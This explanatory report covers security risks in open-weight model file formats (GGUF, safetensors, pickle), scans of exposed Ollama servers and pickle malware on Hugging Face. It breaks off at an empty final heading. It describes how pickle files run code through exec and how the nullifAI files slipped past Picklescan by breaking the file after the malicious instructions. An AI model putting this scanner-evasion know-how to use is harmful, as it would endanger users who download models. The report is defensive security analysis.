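# Security risks of widely shared file formats for open-weight language models

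## How language models are stored, compressed and shared

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. Each is distributed as one or a few files, usually in one of three formats: GGUF for compressed models that people run on their own machines, safetensors for most other releases, and the older pickle format. People usually get these files from Hugging Face, a company that runs the main model hub (a website where people upload and download models). For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site in late November 2026.

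Because so many people use so few file formats, a single mistake in the software that reads one of them could expose a large share of users at once. Security researchers call a population of such similar systems a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. Whether open-weight models are a monoculture depends on what their users have in common, which depends on how software saves models to disk and loads them again.

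### Weights, tensors and saved models

A language model predicts what comes next in a text through a long series of calculations. These use billions of numbers called weights or parameters, which training adjusts and which then stay fixed. Programs keep the weights in tensors, which are arrays with one or more dimensions, such as a list (one) or a table (two). Llama 3.1 8B is one of eleven models that Prieto and Abad (2025) ran on small computers for *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models*. It has 32 layers and passes vectors of 4,096 numbers between them, so a square table inside one layer holds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million.

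To save a model, a program writes the tensors to disk one after another, along with metadata that lets another program find each one and put it back in its place. The metadata covers the tensors' shapes, the model's settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the short units (tokens) that the model processes. Chat models usually also come with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The model's arithmetic is normally defined in the program that runs it rather than in the file, though a few formats, such as ONNX, also store a description of it.

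### Why compression decides who can run a model

Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. Many home computers have a graphics card with less memory than that.

Quantization shrinks the file by rounding the model's weights. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. The quantizing program cuts each tensor into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and replaces every weight in the block with the nearest whole multiple of that scale. For example, if a block contains 0.12, −0.33, 0.68 and 0.04, and the scale is 0.1, the program stores 1, −3, 7 and 0, along with the scale. When the model runs, the software multiplies these integers by the scale to get 0.1, −0.3, 0.7 and 0. These weights differ slightly from the originals, but the model usually works almost as well as before.

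The scales also take up space. Q4_0, one of the simpler schemes, stores one 16-bit scale for each block of 32 weights, so it uses 4.5 bits per weight rather than 4. The most commonly used scheme is Q4_K_M, according to *Common AI Model Formats*, an overview by a llama.cpp developer (ngxson, 2025). It stores most tensors at 4 bits and some at 6. AI Nexus' *What is GGUF?* puts its average at 4.8 bits per weight, which comes to 4.8 GB for 8 billion weights. The file for Llama 3.1 8B is closer to 4.9 GB, because the model has slightly more than 8 billion parameters and its mix of tensors averages slightly more than 4.8 bits.

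Shrinking the model from 16 GB to 4.9 GB lets it fit on machines with less memory. Prieto and Abad tried each of their models at full precision and in a 4-bit version. On an NVIDIA Jetson board with 8 GB of memory, the models with 7 billion parameters or more did not fit at full precision. In the 4-bit versions, the 8-billion-parameter models fit, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was still too large.

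Compression also improves speed. A program has to read almost every weight from memory to produce one token, so memory bandwidth limits how fast it can run. The desktop computer in the same tests has a theoretical bandwidth of about 76.7 GB a second, which allows at most about five tokens a second from a 16 GB model and about sixteen from a 4.9 GB one.

Local use of language models took off with this kind of compression. Meta's first Llama release needed NVIDIA hardware, according to *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (Willison, 2026). In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program intended to run the model at 4 bits on a MacBook, with a note that it "was hacked in an evening". Growth has continued since. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, reports that repositories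 declaring GGUF as their library grew by 464% over seven months, compared with 16% for transformers, Hugging Face's own library for defining and running models. Those percentages count repositories, which may have hardly any users, as 85.6% of the models on the hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

### Format, scheme and loader

GGUF is a file format, Q4_K_M is a quantization scheme, and llama.cpp is a program that includes a loader. People use the phrases "a GGUF model", "a Q4_K_M model" and "a llama.cpp model" almost interchangeably, but a flaw in each would affect a different group of users.

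A file format defines how a model is laid out in a file, and a loader is the code that reads that file into memory. A quantization scheme is a method of storing weights with fewer bits, and one format can hold many schemes. The GGUF specification lists 32 number types for tensors, 24 of them quantized. Q4_K_M is a recipe for a whole model that combines several of these types, so it is not on the list.

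GGUF has several loaders. The best known is llama.cpp's, which has spread to many other programs. Sun (2026), in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*, names Ollama, LM Studio and Jan among the tools that run on llama.cpp's engine. Searchfox, an index of Firefox's source code, shows a copy of llama.cpp's GGUF reader in that code. Other programmers have written their own readers from the specification. pkg.go.dev's *GGUF Parser* (2024) documents one in Go, which can inspect a remote file without downloading all of it, and Docs.rs' *Crate gguf* documents another in Rust.

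A bug in llama.cpp's loader affects every program that contains that code until the program's developer adopts the fix. The Rust reader is unaffected unless its author made the same mistake. A flaw in the arithmetic of one quantization scheme affects people who use files in that scheme. Only a flaw in the format's rules would threaten every loader that follows them.

PyTorch, the framework researchers use to build many of their models, saves them by default with pickle, Python's general tool for writing objects to disk. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, so opening a malicious one can run an attacker's code.

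Hugging Face developed safetensors to remove that danger. A safetensors file is a short header in JSON, a common text format for structured data, followed by the tensors. The format has no place for executable code. It is the default in transformers, and ngxson wrote in early 2025 that new models on Hugging Face all use it.

### A GGUF file from first byte to last

The llama.cpp project introduced GGUF in August 2023, according to the UK National Archives' format register entry, *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*. (GGML is the tensor library that llama.cpp is built on.) The formats it replaced stored a model's settings as a list of unlabelled values, so adding a setting could break compatibility with existing models. GGUF labels every value and puts everything a program needs to load the model in a single file, whereas a safetensors release usually has several files.

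Debian's *gguf.md*, the copy of the specification that the Debian Linux distribution carries, gives this order:

| Position | Part | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 0–3 | Magic number | The letters GGUF, which identify the format |
| Bytes 4–7 | Version | 3 in this specification |
| Bytes 8–15 | Tensor count | How many tensors the file holds |
| Bytes 16–23 | Metadata count | How many metadata entries follow |
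| From byte 24 | Metadata | Labelled settings, tokenizer, chat template |
| After the metadata | Tensor table | Name, shape, number type and location of each tensor |
| After the table | Padding | Zero bytes up to a round position |
| After the padding | Weights | The tensors themselves |

A metadata entry has a key, a code for the type of value, and the value. GGUF puts an 8-byte length before each piece of text, and the loader takes that many bytes as the text, since there is no end marker. The entry that gives a Llama model's architecture therefore occupies 45 bytes: 8 for the length of the key, 20 for the key `general.architecture`, 4 for the type code, 8 for the length of the value and 5 for the word `llama`. Other entries hold the maximum context length, the number of layers and the type of tokenizer, as Mintlify's documentation pages for the format show. A value can also be an array,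 with its own type code and 8-byte count, and an array can contain other arrays. The chat template is stored as ordinary text in one of these entries, under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`.

The tensor table has one entry for each tensor. The entry holds a name of at most 64 bytes, the number of dimensions (currently no more than four), the length of each dimension as an 8-byte number, the type code, and an offset, which is the distance from the start of the weights section to the tensor's first byte. It does not include the tensor's size in bytes, so the loader has to calculate this by multiplying the dimensions together and allowing for the number of bits per weight. A 4,096 by 4,096 tensor at 16 bits per weight takes up 33,554,432 bytes.

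Padding follows the tensor table because every tensor has to start at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, which is 32 unless the metadata sets another. If the table ends at byte 5,000, the program writing the file adds 24 zero bytes and the weights begin at byte 5,024. This alignment lets a program loading the model use mmap, an operating system facility that makes the file on disk appear as part of memory, so the program can read weights as needed without copying the whole file first.

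The weights fill the rest of the file, which is nearly all of it for an 8-billion-parameter model. Düzgün explains that programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the byte ranges that the header and table point to, so they ignore any bytes that someone has added after the last tensor.

### How reading a file can go wrong

The author of a GGUF file chooses every length, count and offset in it, and a hostile author may choose values that cause memory errors in the program that loads it. A running program keeps much of its data on the heap, a region of memory from which it requests blocks in the sizes it calculates it needs. Reading or writing outside the requested block is called an out-of-bounds access. An out-of-bounds read can expose nearby data, such as passwords or another user's conversation, and an out-of-bounds write can crash the program or, at worst, let an attacker take control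 of it. One common cause is integer overflow, where the result of a calculation is too large for its storage and wraps round to a small number. The largest 8-bit number is 255, for example, so 200 + 100 comes out as 44. A loader's 64-bit numbers can be far larger, but an attacker can enter tensor dimensions large enough to overflow those too. The loader then requests a block that is too small for the tensor and writes data past the end of it.

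Once reported, such a flaw normally receives a CVE number, a public identifier made up of the year and a serial number. Many CVE entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. The basic score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage that would do to an affected system. It doesn't account for how many systems run the software, so a flaw in a program with a hundred users can score the same as one in a program with a hundred million.

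### From the developer to the user's machine

There is usually a third party between a model's developer and the person who runs it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team uploads the weights of Qwen3-8B to Hugging Face as 16-bit safetensors files. Somebody else downloads them, converts them to a GGUF file with a script that comes with llama.cpp, and then makes smaller versions with llama.cpp's quantization tool. The gguf-my-repo page on Hugging Face does the same job without a local download. Whoever converts the weights uploads the results under their own account, often at several levels of compression, and users choose the one that fits in their computer's memory.

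Users can open a GGUF file in several programs. People who are comfortable with a command line can use llama.cpp directly. Ollama adds simpler commands and a small server to llama.cpp. It has its own registry and can also download any GGUF file from Hugging Face. LM Studio is a desktop application with a chat window. Companies that serve many users from large graphics cards often choose vLLM, which typically loads the developer's safetensors files unchanged, though it can also read GGUF. Models that reach users through a third party are therefore mainly compressed ones run locally.

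Developers publish few of the GGUF conversions of their models. Of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Qwen had published 54, or about one in 530, according to The AI Wire's summary of a Hugging Face report. The summary's other main figure for Qwen, 151,448 derivative models, matches a passage that Constellation Research quotes from the report, which gives some confidence in the rest of the summary. The number of derivative models has since passed 170,000, according to an article on Hugging Face's autumn report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published on 1 December (*Hugging Face报告*, 2026).

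A few accounts do much of this work. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face Transformers, 이제 GGUF 가중치도 지원하여 바로 불러와 실행 가능* (2026), a Korean post on GGUF support in transformers, names four: ggml-org (the llama.cpp team's account), Unsloth, LM Studio Community and an uploader named bartowski. Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivative models on the whole hub, behind Qwen and Google.

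The person who converts a model chooses the quantization scheme and writes the metadata, including the chat template, into a new file. A safetensors release keeps the template in a small separate text file that anyone can open and edit, but ngxson points out that changing it in GGUF requires using a special script to write a new copy of the model. Users also can't verify a quantized file by comparing it byte by byte with the developer's original, because rounding has changed nearly every weight, so they must either repeat the conversion or trust the converter.

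Downloads are even more lopsided than uploads. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of all downloads from the Hugging Face hub. Hugging Face cautions in its report that hub activity leaves out private deployments and use through paid online services, so the figure is weak evidence of which models people run.

### ggml.ai joins Hugging Face

On 20 February 2026 Hugging Face announced that ggml.ai, Gerganov's company and the maker of llama.cpp and GGUF, was joining it, bringing together the organisations behind these formats. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) says that little will change for the project: Gerganov and the team will keep full technical autonomy and continue to work on llama.cpp full time, the code will stay open source, and Hugging Face will provide long-term funding. The post also gives the aims of "making llama.cpp ubiquitous and readily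 available everywhere" and of making it possible to bring a new model from transformers to llama.cpp with nearly one click.

Hugging Face now runs the largest hub, maintains transformers, created safetensors and employs the core developers of GGUF and its most widely copied loader. Transformers could open GGUF files from May 2024, but it expanded every weight to full size on loading, which lost the memory savings. In September 2026 Hugging Face released a version that keeps the weights compressed while the model runs, at first for Macs with Apple's own chips and for one family of Qwen models. Llama.cpp reached version 1.0.0 on 13 November (Bevenius, 2026, *llama.cpp v1.0.0*).

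Closer integration brings more people to the same format and perhaps to the same code, so any one mistake can do more harm. But it also gives that code a paid team and steady funding, which many open-source projects of similar reach lack. Hugging Face does not control the programs that have copied llama.cpp's code. When Gerganov's team repairs a flaw, users of Ollama or LM Studio get the repair only after those programs' makers adopt the new code and the users install the update.

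## The scan of 175,108 public Ollama servers: how concentrated formats are

The most direct evidence of a monoculture is a scan of the internet for servers running Ollama, described in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that scans the public internet. Over 293 days in 2025, they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines that answer at a public address) in 130 countries. They concluded that the hosts run the same few models in the same formats, which makes them a "brittle monoculture".

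An Ollama server doesn't require a password. Anyone who can reach it can request a list of its models, including each model's name, size and quantization level, according to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a post on the Insecure Stack newsletter about similar servers in Europe. Researchers can use these lists to survey which models are installed on public servers.

### What the scan found

Q4_K_M, the 4-bit scheme in the worked example of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, appeared on 48% of hosts. Of all the quantizations observed, 72% were 4-bit schemes, including others such as Q4_0, and 19% were 16-bit weights. The 48% is a share of hosts, not quantizations, and counts any host with at least one Q4_K_M model. Many hosts had several models, with an average of three per observation in March and four by the autumn.

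Q4_K_M ranked first on university networks, large clouds, small hosting companies and home connections alike. SentinelLABS attributes this to hardware, since a model has to fit in the memory people have. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), a separate one-day survey, is consistent with these findings. About 40% of the models running that day took up between 2 and 5 GB, the range that includes an 8-billion-parameter model at Q4_K_M, and 87% took up less than 10 GB.

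SentinelLABS ranked model families by observations, by hosts, and by the number of days each host was online. Llama came first, Qwen2 second and Gemma2 third in all three rankings. Llama and Qwen2 models were both present on 40,694 hosts, or 23% of the total. Ollama labels models by architecture, so these families probably include some models from other developers. DeepSeek, for example, built its smaller R1 models on Qwen and Llama.

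The servers are spread across 4,032 separately run networks. Telecom networks, which include home internet providers, account for 56% of servers under one classification. Under a broader one, the largest cloud companies and the telecom and residential networks each account for 32%. No single company could shut down or update all of these servers, yet their owners have mostly chosen the same software and models.

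### Which flaws the warning fits

SentinelLABS warns that "a vulnerability in how specific quantized models handle tokens" might affect "a substantial portion of the exposed ecosystem simultaneously". It considers the danger greatest for widely used formats like Q4_K_M. The study later describes the hypothetical flaw as one in how a particular quantized architecture processes certain token sequences.

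Q4_K_M is a quantization scheme, though, and the file format on these hosts is GGUF. Ollama runs GGUF, so nearly every host in the scan would have it whatever its owner preferred. The 48% figure is therefore too low for a flaw in Ollama's GGUF loader, since a host with only 8-bit models uses the same loader. Whether that host is vulnerable depends on its version of Ollama. The scan can't show GGUF's share among open-weight models in general, because it covered only Ollama servers.

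Handling tokens is also separate from reading a file. To exploit a flaw in the loader, an attacker has to get a malicious file onto the machine. The server handles tokens later, each time it processes a message, so an attacker who found a flaw there would only have to send text.

SentinelLABS gives no example of such a token flaw, and it is hard to see why models would share one because they use the same quantization scheme. A model's tokenizer splits text the same way whether the weights have 4 bits or 16. Two models at Q4_K_M store their weights in the same format, but the weights themselves differ, so a token sequence that makes a Llama model misbehave need not affect a Gemma model. A flaw in the behaviour of one compressed model would affect the hosts that have that model in that scheme, which are some fraction of the 48%. SentinelLABS doesn't give a host count for any combination of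 model and scheme.

A bug in the code that does Q4_K_M's arithmetic would fit the warning better, but the 48% would not measure the share of exposed servers it could affect either. A copy of Ollama contains the code for every scheme it supports, including those its owner doesn't use. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* points out that anyone who can reach an exposed server can make it download, create or delete models. So an attacker could give a Q4_K_M model to a host that lacked one. On a private machine, where the owner chooses the files, the share of people who use a scheme is a better guide to how many a bug in it could harm.

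### Hosts that stay online

Applying the 48% share to all 175,108 hosts gives about 84,000 machines, but they were not all online at the same time. About 63,000 hosts (36%) appeared in only one observation. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared in more than 100 observations each and supplied nearly 76% of the data. Core hosts appeared about 240 times on average, compared with about 11 times for the other hosts.

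If Q4_K_M is as common in the core as among all hosts, about 11,000 core hosts have it (48% of 23,000). This assumes the same share because SentinelLABS gives the figure only for all hosts. The assumption has some support, since Q4_K_M ranks first on every type of network. The true share in the core may well be higher, because a machine observed 240 times has had many more chances to show a Q4_K_M model than one observed once. Even if every core host had one, the total would be 23,000, little more than a quarter of 84,000.

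The larger number may also count some machines more than once, because internet scans usually identify a host by its IP address, and many home connections change IP address periodically.

SentinelLABS found a core of about 5,000 hosts that were online 87% of the time on average and had nearly two models running. These hosts matter most to an attacker. Over 48% of all hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other software, so an attacker who gained control of one of these hosts might get access to more than the model.

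### Whether Ollama accepts outside connections by default

Sources disagree about how these servers became public. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) says that Ollama exposes its interface publicly by default. *Bleeding Llama* (Cyera, 2026), an advisory about a memory leak in Ollama, also says that Ollama listens on all network interfaces.

Ollama listens at 127.0.0.1, port 11434, by default, according to its documentation and SentinelLABS. That address always means the computer itself, so no other machine can connect. To open the server to others, the owner changes one setting, usually to 0.0.0.0, which means every network interface the machine has.

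Docker probably explains the disagreement. It runs a program inside a container, an isolated environment with its own internal network. If the program listened only at 127.0.0.1 inside the container, even the computer running the container couldn't reach it. The cloud-security company Wiz, in its account of a 2024 Ollama flaw, says that standard Linux installations listen locally, while the Docker version listens on 0.0.0.0. Ollama's Docker instructions also publish port 11434, and Docker publishes a port on all of the computer's network interfaces unless the user specifies an interface. Someone who follows these instructions on a rented server with a public address and no firewall therefore exposes Ollama to the internet without changing any of its settings. At home, a router would normally block outside connections.

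The scan includes only hosts whose owners changed a setting, used a container or passed outside traffic to Ollama through another program. Someone who runs Ollama on a laptop for private use would not appear in it. Cyera mentions 100 million downloads of Ollama's Docker image, which suggests that private use is far larger, but one machine can download the image many times.

Private users have the same memory limits, so they probably favour 4-bit models too. But they may get security fixes sooner, because Ollama downloads updates automatically on macOS and Windows, while Linux users have to run the installation script again. Most cloud servers run Linux, so old flaws may remain unpatched longest on the machines that are easiest to reach.

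### Counts from 1,100 to 300,000

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers differ by a factor of more than 200. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers*, which has the lowest count, used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Hou and colleagues used FOFA, a similar search engine, and CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026) compared results from Shodan and Censys.

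| Source | Date of count | Method | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | FOFA search | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS | March to December 2025 | All hosts seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan search | Over 1,100 |
| Censys | September 2025 | One-day snapshot | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely honeypots |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Shodan search | Over 25,000 |
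| Cyera | Published 5 May 2026 | Not given | About 300,000 |
| CyberDesserts | 11 May 2026 | Shodan and Censys compared | 25,000–30,000 |

Much of the difference comes from how long each count ran. SentinelLABS included every host that appeared at any point in 293 days, while Censys counted hosts on one day within that period. A one-day count mostly catches machines that are always on, which would explain why Censys's total of 21,100 hosts is close to the persistent core of 23,000.

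Honeypots, which are decoys that imitate vulnerable servers to record attacks, can also inflate the count. Censys suspected them in its own scan because more than half of the hosts it found were in a single Amazon network, and over 70% of those ran 49 or more services each. At Hetzner, the next largest network outside Amazon, no host ran more than 26. Excluding every host with more than 45 services reduced Censys's total to about 10,600.

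SentinelLABS does not mention such a filter. Decoys tend to run without interruption, so they would end up in its persistent core. If half the core were decoys, as in Censys's snapshot, the estimate of 11,000 Q4_K_M hosts would fall to about 5,500.

Server counts depend heavily on the search engine. Censys found 21,100 hosts in the same month that Cisco found 1,139 with Shodan, so Shodan was evidently missing most of them. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated Cisco's search seven months later, in April 2026, found 22 times as many servers, and argued that better indexing could not explain the whole increase. Measured against the Censys count, the real growth may have been closer to a fifth than to 22-fold.

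The two large counts from outside SentinelLABS are harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues' figure comes from FOFA, an index, so it may include servers that had already gone offline. Cyera's advisory gives a count of 300,000 without explaining how it was made, and another count from the same week was a tenth that size. Hou and colleagues report a similar total, 320,102, but it covers fifteen programs, including Jupyter Notebook, a general tool for writing and running code. There is no evidence that Cyera's figure comes from that total.

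The best supported estimate of how many servers were exposed at once in spring 2026 is 25,000 to 30,000, because two search engines roughly agree on it. It may include many honeypots. Few of the machines are busy. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found that between 8% and 12% of 254 European hosts had a model loaded in memory when checked.

### GGUF and safetensors on Hugging Face

Hugging Face holds models in every format, so its statistics might supply the comparison that a scan of Ollama can't.

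The number of repositories declaring GGUF grew by 464% over seven months, while the number of all public model repositories on the hub rose by 22%, from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, according to The AI Wire. Some of the growth in GGUF could come from owners adding the label to older repositories. The AI Wire doesn't give the total number of GGUF repositories, but the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models alone make up about 1% of the hub.

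*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough upper end for GGUF's share of models. It covers 66,909 established models and counts a model as quantized if its name or tags contain terms such as "gguf", "gptq" or "4bit". By that test, 14.7% of the most-liked tenth and 31.1% of the least-liked 80% were quantized, or about 29% of the two groups combined. GGUF models are only some of these, and the paper does not count them separately. It also excludes every repository created after August 2025, so it misses the growth in 2026.

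Wu and colleagues suggest that people treat a quantized release as a way to run a model they already know, so they download it without giving it a like. Counting likes would therefore understate GGUF's importance.

Estimates of safetensors' share vary even more, because they use different totals. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted 22,834 model files in 4,023 repositories, of which 9,368, or 41%, were safetensors. Pickle was the most common of the other formats. File counts can distort the share because a large model is often split into many safetensors files and a repository may hold the same model in two formats. The share is far higher among new models, and ngxson put it at 100% in early 2025.

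The hub has also changed since that count of files. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) used a list of 996,939 repositories from August 2024, less than a third as many as Düzgün scanned in November 2026.

A format's share can shrink to a few percent when the total includes every repository on the hub. Wu and colleagues began with 2,669,509 repositories and removed recent ones, those smaller than 300 MiB (about 315 MB) and those with fewer than two likes, which left 2.5%. If 60,000 of the remaining models used safetensors (an invented figure), they would make up 90% of these established models but 2% of the hub. Neither percentage would measure the share of running models that use the format.

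### Why downloads don't measure use

Weighting each repository by its downloads would reduce the influence of models that nobody uses, but a few models would dominate the result. In a spring review of its hub, Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most-downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, receive 49.6% of all downloads.

Most of the leading models are not chat models. The AI Wire reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 7 million a day. It is a small embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a search program can compare passages by meaning. Automated systems download such models repeatedly, and Hugging Face acknowledges that this inflates the counts for small models. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among repositories that declare their size, according to theCUBE Research's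 *State of Open Models in 2026*.

Model age also skews the figures. Thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022, the year before GGUF appeared, so format shares weighted by downloads would largely reflect the formats embedding models used before local chat models became popular.

Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines, and models from Ollama's own registry don't pass through Hugging Face. Hugging Face also shows only one count per repository, so if a repository offers several formats, there is no way to tell from the count which one people downloaded.

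Even Hugging Face's own reports are difficult to compare. In March it said that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads, and in August it put the figure at 85.6%. The two reports must have counted differently, because new repositories can't explain the change. If half of the 2.43 million repositories in January and every one added by August had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would be only about 59%.

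### Formats on large servers

The server program vLLM can read GGUF files, but its *GGUF* documentation calls this support "highly experimental and under-optimized" and warns that it may not work with other features. A post by vLLM (2025) about Docker Model Runner, a tool for running models in containers, pairs safetensors with vLLM and GGUF with llama.cpp. It recommends llama.cpp for local experiments and vLLM for large-scale service. If operators follow this advice, a flaw in GGUF's loader would not affect most vLLM servers.

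Scans find few vLLM servers. Hou and colleagues counted 6,077, about one for every 26 running Ollama. CyberDesserts also found few, and suggests that companies usually place vLLM behind a proxy, a separate server that passes requests on, where a scan would not recognise it. One vLLM server can also answer thousands of people, while a copy of Ollama on a laptop may have a single user. GGUF could therefore lead by number of machines while safetensors leads by number of people served.

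None of these studies measured which formats vLLM servers load, how many people depend on each server, or which models run on private computers. Without that data, nobody can work out what share of all open-weight model users a flaw in GGUF would reach. Among Ollama users, it would reach nearly everyone whose version contains the flaw.

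## Pickle: a model format that can run code

When a program opens a pickle file with Python's standard pickle module, it runs whatever functions the file names. This is correct behavior under the format's rules, so every program that follows them carries the same risk. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about this back to 2011.

### How a file can call a function

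Pickle can save almost any Python object, including ones that Python can only rebuild by calling a function. A pickle file is therefore a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Python carries out these instructions in order on a small virtual machine, a simulated computer. The machine keeps the values it is working on in a stack, adding and removing them at the top.

Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* gives a harmless example in which saving one short sentence produces a pickle file of five instructions. The important one puts the sentence on the stack, and the last one stops the machine, which returns whatever is on top of the stack.

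The example then adds a few instructions at the front of a similar file. The first imports `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs text as a program, and puts it on the stack. Another adds the text of a one-line program that displays a message. An instruction called REDUCE then takes the function and the text off the stack and calls the function on the text. The machine then loads the sentence as before, so whoever opened the file gets the right data but also sees an unexpected message. An attacker would replace the one-line program with one that copies passwords, for example, and the model could still load normally afterwards.

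A pickle file can't contain a new function, only the names of functions that are already on the computer. This gives little protection, because the file can name `exec`, a function built into Python that runs any Python code passed to it as text.

Harmless models also use pickle's instructions to call functions. A Python class can specify a function that rebuilds its objects, and pickle writes that function's name and arguments into the file. Pickle rebuilds PyTorch tensors this way, so a loader that refused every call couldn't open an ordinary PyTorch model. A defence has to distinguish the calls a model needs from those an attacker added.

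### How many models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues recorded the formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, at ten points over about two years. The number of such repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661 by the last point, in March 2025. By then, 44.9% held at least one pickle file, and 21% held models only in pickle format. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Kellas and colleagues also report a count of 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of the total rather than 21% if it is from the final month.

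Users downloaded pickle-only repositories over 400 million times a month, and the number was rising. They downloaded repositories with both pickle and safetensors files another 1.7 billion times, though many of them may have taken only the safetensors copy.

Many of these models are not chat models. The libraries that Kellas and colleagues examined include PyAnnote, which processes recorded speech, and YOLO, which finds objects in photographs. The most downloaded group in their test set was 76 models from sentence-transformers, a library for embedding models. Together, these models were downloaded 204 million times in March 2025.

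In large language model releases, pickle is now mostly used for secondary files. Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released as safetensors, while Llama 3.1 also included a pickle copy. People who adapt these models sometimes upload an extra pickle file that records their training settings. A program can run the model without opening that file, so it mainly endangers people who want to inspect or reuse the settings.

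Developers still publish pickle files. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on a new pickle scanner, found 10,125 possible pickle files, judging by their extensions, in repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. Hugging Face's scanner had returned pickle results for 8,859 of them. The most popular repository had 7.2 million downloads a month, and the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Because the paper counts files rather than repositories, its figures don't show whether pickle's share has fallen since March 2025.

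### Scanners that look for forbidden functions

By 2025 almost all the malicious models that researchers had found on Hugging Face were pickle files. Hugging Face scans every pickle file that users upload. Without running the file, the scanner lists the functions it imports and highlights any that look suspicious. Of the 8,859 files in *DITTO*, the scanner had marked 5,840 as safe, 21 as unsafe and 2,998, about a third, as needing caution, which left users to decide whether to load them.

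Hugging Face warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof". A scanner that relies on a list of forbidden functions will miss any dangerous function its developers didn't think of, and attackers can search a very large number of Python add-on libraries for one. Kellas and colleagues built two test models that got past two leading scanners. One model used functions that weren't on the lists, and the other reached forbidden functions indirectly.

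Attackers can also exploit differences between how a scanner reads a file and how Python does. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged as unsafe. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI. Each model contained a program that connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever was at that address control of the victim's computer. The malicious instructions came first in each file, shortly before a point that caused an error.

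Picklescan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, so an error in the file ended the scan before it could flag any. Python executes each pickle instruction as it reads it, so the attacker's program runs before Python reaches the error. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless file that wrote text to disk. Picklescan flagged the intact file, but when the researchers damaged it near the end, Picklescan reported only an error, and opening the file still wrote the text.

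The two models were probably trials. They didn't imitate any popular model, and they were compressed in a format that PyTorch's normal loading function can't open. The compression may also have helped hide them from the scanner. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to recognise dangerous functions in broken files.

That repair closed one gap in one scanner. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) still got specially made files past most of the scanners they tried. The files got past PyTorch's own restricted loader only when the victim had also installed a software package from the attacker.

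### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch opens saved models with `torch.load`. Since version 1.13, released in 2022, this function has had a `weights_only` setting, which replaces Python's pickle machine with a stricter one. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explains in *BC-Breaking Change* that the stricter machine imports nothing and calls only functions on a short approved list, which ordinary tensors need. A scanner lets through any function its developers overlooked, whereas this loader refuses it.

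For more than two years, users had to turn the protection on themselves. It became the default in PyTorch 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). To show why the old default was unsafe, mikaylagawarecki cited a case at ByteDance in which an intern attacked model training on a large cluster, partly by putting malicious code into saved checkpoints.

The restricted loader can't open every legitimate model. Kellas and colleagues could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed a function not on the approved list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. They used 36 unapproved functions in total, many from widely used libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's transformers.

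A user who wants to load such a model can add the missing functions to the list or turn the protection off. Often the library's developers have already made that choice. The maintainers of flair, a text-analysis library, turned off the restricted loader in their own code so that their models would keep working. Hugging Face's scanner marks some imports as suspicious in one flair model, which finds names in English text and has over a million downloads. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to go through its instructions and then read flair's source code, which few users would do for every model they download.

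### A separate policy for each library

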